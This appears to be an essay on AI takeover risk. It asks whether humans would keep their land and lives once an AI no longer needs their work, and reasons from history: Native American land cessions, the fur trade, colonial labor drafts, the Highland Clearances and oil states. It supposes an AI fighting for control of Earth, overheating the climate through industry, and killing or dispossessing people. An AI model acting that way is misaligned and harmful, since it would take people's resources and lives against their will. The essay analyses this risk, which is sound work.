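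The AI might make Earth uninhabitable by heating it, even if it never wanted the farms. Almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but nuclear reactors and fossil fuels add heat. Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or 121,000 terawatts, and has to radiate the same amount to space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an extra 1 percent of heat raises that temperature by about a quarter of 1 percent, or 0.7°C.

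Energy use would reach that level after six doublings from today's 19 terawatts. After ten doublings, the warming would be about 11°C, not counting melting ice and other effects that could add to it. Matching the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, an industry that stayed on Earth and did not rely on sunlight could ruin the climate within a decade, while still using less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

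Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrialization is a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. An AI could avoid most of that damage by moving its heavy industry into space early, which is presumably part of what the month's delay would allow. A patient AI with no rivals might accept the delay, but one fighting for control of Earth would care more about the resources it could use that year. The land and power people use would be a large share of those resources.

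Upkeep is therefore most likely to exceed the value of human work once machines can do nearly all of that work, and the gap would matter most while the AI still depends on Earth's land and energy. Before machines can do that much, the AI would need people for many jobs and could not use much of what they live on. Once the AI can use the Sun's output, people might still consume more than they produce, but their upkeep would be such a small share of its resources that a slight risk in killing them, or payment from someone else, might be enough to save them.

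## How people fared when their land was wanted more than their work

Conquerors and landlords have often had to choose between using people's work and using the land they lived on. Unlike working horses, these people could bargain, sign treaties, move away or fight. If valuable work protects people, they should have kept their land while someone stronger needed their work, and lost it soon after that need ended.

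The historical record only partly fits this. Disease, weapons and law often changed at the same time as the demand for people's work, and any of them could explain why people lost their land.

### Buying land and taking it

Settlers and Native Americans bargained over land in some periods and fought over it in others. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) attributed the difference to what each side expected from a war. As in Salib and Goldstein's example of a war between people and AIs, there is usually a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and its terms depend on who would probably win and who would bear the losses.

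In this invented example, a piece of land is worth 100 to a tribe and 100 to settlers, and a war would cost each side 20.

| Situation | Tribe expects from war | Settlers expect from war | Prices both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side is equally likely to win | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| Settlers have a 70% chance of winning | 10 | 50 | 10 to 50 |
| The same, but distant taxpayers bear the settlers' costs | 10 | 70 | 10 to 30 |
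| The same, and settlers also gain 25 from the fighting itself | 10 | 95 | None |

Anderson and McChesney thought the permanent US army made war over land more likely on the frontier. Before, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. With an army, taxpayers elsewhere paid for the war, and officers could win promotions and bigger budgets by fighting it.

Early American leaders knew that wars were expensive and destructive. *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades's legal history of how the United States acquired Native land, quotes George Washington advising Congress in 1783 that buying the land would be cheaper than driving people off it. King Philip's War of the 1670s had killed one in twelve of the men in Plymouth Colony and damaged or destroyed over half its towns. By the twentieth century, the United States had paid about $800 million for Native land, according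 to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties with Native American tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. According to the Mises Institute, Anderson and McChesney estimated that the army raised for the Mexican War of 1846–48 added almost 12 battles a year, and the build-up around the Civil War about 25, after allowing for population growth and newly settled land. But settlers were reaching the Plains as the army grew. Eastern tribes mostly farmed land with clear boundaries, while Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder to settle who could sell what, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a larger army from the effect of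 less certain land rights.

Treaties were also a poor sign of free exchange, so a count of treaties and battles can understate coercion. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the Southeast against the wishes of its government. The U.S. Army then marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

Kades calls "raid or trade" a false choice because American negotiators combined payment with threats, bluffs and fraud. From 1823 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that only the government could buy Native land, so buyers could not bid against each other. In the model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020), settlers use violence before they make an offer because it lets them pay less. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a similar idea on actual treaties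 and concluded that the government's military strength had lowered the prices it paid.

The prices could be very low. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $1.25. Some of the difference covered the cost of surveying the land and waiting years for buyers. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee Sioux fought and lost a short war to get the land back.

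Falling demand for Native people's work cannot explain most of this, because settlers who came to farm had never had much use for it. But more settlers now wanted land, and they could take it more easily. The Cherokee were productive farmers, but that mainly made their land more attractive. In Michigan, where the soil and climate drew fewer settlers than Georgia's, officials also urged Native communities to go west in the 1830s. Most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 people left.

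After the Civil War, Grenville Dodge, the chief engineer of the Union Pacific Railroad, proposed making Plains Indians build the railroad bed under army guard. The government rejected the idea. The recent abolition of slavery may be enough to explain this, but the railroad also needed the Indians' land and not their labor, since it could hire Irish immigrants and army veterans.

### The fur trade

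Fur traders needed Native people far more than farmers did. After the Hudson's Bay Company received its royal charter in 1670, it built posts along the coast and waited for Native hunters and middlemen to bring furs. French traders went inland to meet them. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Native peoples than the British did because French traders depended on Native hunters, while British farming destroyed the forests those hunters relied on.

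But the military balance may also explain the peace. Kades also cites the historian Richard White, who found that Europeans and the peoples of the Great Lakes accommodated each other while neither could get its way by force. The French were few, and they needed Native peoples both as trappers and as allies against the British. Since the need for trappers and the military balance both favored Native peoples, we can't tell how much each protected them.

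The trade also includes an early case of technology replacing Native work. Hatters needed some beaver pelts that Native people had worn for a year or more, because wear removed the long outer hairs and made the wool underneath easier to turn into felt. According to Carlos and Lewis's history of the trade, a worn pelt sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings from 1713 to 1726, and a fresh one for 5.5. Hatters then learned to treat fresh pelts with mercury and nitric acid. From 1730 to 1770, fresh pelts sold for more than worn ones in almost every year.

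This did not make Native people less important to the trade, because people were still needed to catch the beavers. Demand for hats was growing, and the average price of a pelt rose from a little over 5 shillings around 1720 to over 12 between 1746 and 1763. The eCampusOntario textbook *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* describes an initial rise in living standards among the peoples who supplied the furs. Losing one task to a machine or a chemical can leave workers better off if it makes the rest of their work more valuable, as railways did for horses.

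The fur trade was vulnerable because it depended on beavers. The company's post at Fort Albany took in about 19,000 pelts a year from 1700 to 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting after the 1730s cut the beaver population around Hudson Bay to about half the level that would have sustained the largest harvest. In the nineteenth century, silk replaced beaver in fashionable hats.

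Trade could also become a way to get land. In 1803 Thomas Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native leaders run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. Similarly, in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, the more people depend on settlers' goods, the more profitable it is for settlers to make an offer those people will accept.

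On the Canadian prairies, Native people lost land after the fur trade became much less important and their work lost value. Canada acquired the Hudson's Bay Company's claim to the region in 1870 and signed seven treaties between 1871 and 1877, which opened the land to farmers and a railway. But smallpox had also killed many Native people, the bison were disappearing, and officials later withheld food from hungry bands to make them move to reserves.

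Events farther north suggest that the demand for land mattered more than the decline in furs. Few farmers wanted the subarctic forest, and people there went on trapping for the company. The government showed little interest in treaties there until it had another reason to want the land. It made one in 1899, after the Klondike gold rush, and another in 1921, a year after drillers struck oil on the Mackenzie River. People in both areas were still earning money from furs at the time.

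### Colonies that wanted workers

Kades opens with Alexis de Tocqueville's 1835 comparison of Spanish and American conquest. Tocqueville wrote that the Spaniards committed terrible atrocities but neither exterminated the Native population nor took away all its rights, whereas the Americans had done both, calmly and legally.

Spain's colonies depended on Native labor, which explains part of the difference. In 1573 the viceroy of Peru ordered communities across the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men each year to mines such as Potosí. This draft, the *mita*, lasted until 1812 and killed many of the men it took. Spanish law still recognized Native towns' rights to their land, partly because a town without land could not pay tribute or feed the next group of miners. Colonists often took that land anyway, but the Crown had a financial reason to limit the losses.

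Employers' demand for Native labor kept communities in existence but did not give them decent lives. Central Mexico probably lost 80 to 90 percent of its Native population in the century after conquest, mostly to disease. As workers became scarce, their labor grew more valuable and employers competed to control them. Meanwhile, ranchers moved onto the emptied land.

The comparison with English colonies is an imperfect test of whether the need for Native labor protected Native people. Spain conquered millions of farmers who already paid tribute to Aztec and Inca rulers, and it could take over an existing system of forced labor. The English found far fewer people, who were harder to control, and brought in servants and enslaved Africans instead. A dense population gave the Spanish a reason to use Native labor, but it also meant more people would survive whatever the Spanish did.

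Argentina is a better check because it inherited Spanish law and language. Between 1878 and 1885, its army conquered the thinly populated southern plains and Patagonia for ranching, which needed a lot of land and few workers. The army killed or drove out many of the people living there. A difference between Spanish and English culture can't explain that outcome, although modern rifles and railways made the conquest much easier.

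South Africa's history fits poorly with the idea that useful people keep their land. Its gold mines and white-owned farms relied on African workers, yet a 1913 law reserved only about 7 percent of the country for African landowners. Families who could feed themselves from their own land had less reason to accept low pay, so employers had an interest in taking that land, which is consistent with Domar's theory of scarce labor. An AI that still needed human workers might likewise take people's land to get them to work for it.

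### The Highland Clearances

In the Scottish Highlands the landlords and many of their tenants spoke the same language, and some claimed the same ancestors. Chiefs had long valued tenants as fighters. After the failed uprising of 1745, the British government broke their military power, and the chiefs increasingly wanted rent from their land. Sheep farmers from the south could pay much more for a valley than the families who lived in it, and they needed only a few shepherds.

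The best-known removals took place on the Sutherland estate between 1807 and 1821. To clear land for sheep, its managers moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, burning some houses so that nobody could return. The landlords still wanted these people's work, so the plots were made too small to live on, which would force them to fish and do other work on the coast.

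Before their tenants' work lost its value, landlords on the western coast and islands made large profits from kelp, seaweed that the tenants gathered and burned to make alkali for soap and glass. The work needed many people, so landlords tried to keep them from leaving. They lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which was officially meant to protect emigrants from bad conditions at sea but also made the voyage too expensive for many of them.

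The price of kelp fell from about £20 a ton around 1810 to less than £5 by the 1830s. Cheap foreign alkali had returned to the market after the Napoleonic Wars, and factories later began making soda from salt. Landlords who had lobbied to keep their tenants now wanted them to leave. When the potato crop failed from 1846, some paid for passages to Canada and evicted people who would not go. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped more than 1,500 people from South Uist and Barra, some of them by force.

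This is the clearest case in which falling demand for people's work came before their removal, but even here it was not the only cause. The famine had left tenants unable to pay rent and landlords liable for their relief, many estates were deep in debt, and some officials openly despised Gaelic speakers as a lazy race. Gordon could act on any of these motives only because most tenants held their land from year to year and had no legal right to stay.

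That changed in 1886, when Parliament gave the remaining small tenants, known as crofters, secure tenure and a commission to set fair rents. The crofters had refused to pay rent, occupied sheep farms and fought the police, and after the voting reforms of 1884 they elected their own members of Parliament. Their work had not become valuable again, but their votes and the disorder gave them leverage.

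### People whom rulers support without needing their work

Several governments that rely on oil revenue treat their citizens generously, although they hardly need the citizens' taxes or work. Kuwait charges no personal income tax and employs most working citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982.

In the Gulf states, the people who do most of the work often fare worse than those who do less. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and built its roads and stadiums. For decades they could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens did far less of this work but lived far better, because they belonged to the nation and the rulers wanted their loyalty.

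Some rulers also share oil wealth partly out of fear. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on its citizens. Other rulers have shared much less. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich after oil companies found large reserves in the 1990s, while most people stayed poor.

*The Intelligence Curse* (L Rudolf L, 2025), an essay series about what happens when AI replaces human work, treats countries rich in oil or minerals as a warning. Economists use the term *resource curse* when ordinary people in such countries do worse than people in countries with more varied economies. The series argues that states and companies earning most of their money from AI would, like oil-funded governments, have little need to invest in ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about states that live on taxes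 from AI.

The essays are about people who control AI, so they allow for rulers with some loyalty to their citizens. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that it avoids discussing the risk of human extinction. One of its writers replied that the case for making AI safe holds even if the worst outcome is a lesser catastrophe, and that they wrote mainly for a wider audience. But the resource curse may understate the danger from an AI that needs no human supporters, because even the worst oil-funded dictator depends on human soldiers and officials and must keep at least those people content.

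The institutions a country has before it becomes rich also seem to affect who benefits from its oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when drillers found oil there in 1969, and voters have since decided how to spend the money. The government also still taxes its citizens heavily, so it never stopped needing them. This suggests that people would do well to secure their share of AI's gains while governments still depend on them.

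Rich democracies also spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. Old people vote, their children care about them, and younger workers expect to grow old. That last reason resembles Assadi's argument that AIs might respect human property because they expect to become obsolete themselves. Expecting to grow old doesn't explain why the same countries support people with severe disabilities from birth. Most taxpayers will never be in that position, but they care somewhat about those people's welfare, which an indifferent AI by definition would not.

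### How far the history applies to AI

In a footnote, Thompson cites Anderson and McChesney's article among many studies showing that people can cooperate without a government. The article supports this for the frontier's early decades, when a war could ruin either side, but it also explains why cooperation broke down once one side could wage war with little loss. That shift took generations in North America. AI abilities have been growing much faster, so people might quickly go from being too strong to rob to being unable to resist.

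Settlers also did much of their damage simply by moving in, which spread disease and left less game to hunt. Kades argues that this did more than warfare to make people sell their land. Similarly, if an AI's industry heated the climate or used up the water, farmland would lose its value to the people living on it, and the AI might not need to drive them off.

Past conquerors were restrained partly by people on their own side. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, outside supporters who make it easier for Indigenous people to resist reduce the violence against them and raise the price they get for their land. An AI would face similar pressure only if other AIs, or people it could not ignore, supported the people whose land it wanted.

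People facing an AI would start with advantages that the Santee Sioux and the crofters lacked. They own nearly all the land and factories, write the laws, and build the machines that might replace them. But Native nations had owned a whole continent, and their treaties protected them poorly once the other side could break its promises with little harm to itself.

Many Highlanders who lost their farms found a living in the mills of Glasgow or on land in Canada, because other employers still needed workers and Canada had land to give away, much of it taken from Native peoples. If machines could do every job for less than a person's upkeep, people who lost their land could not earn a living by working for someone else.
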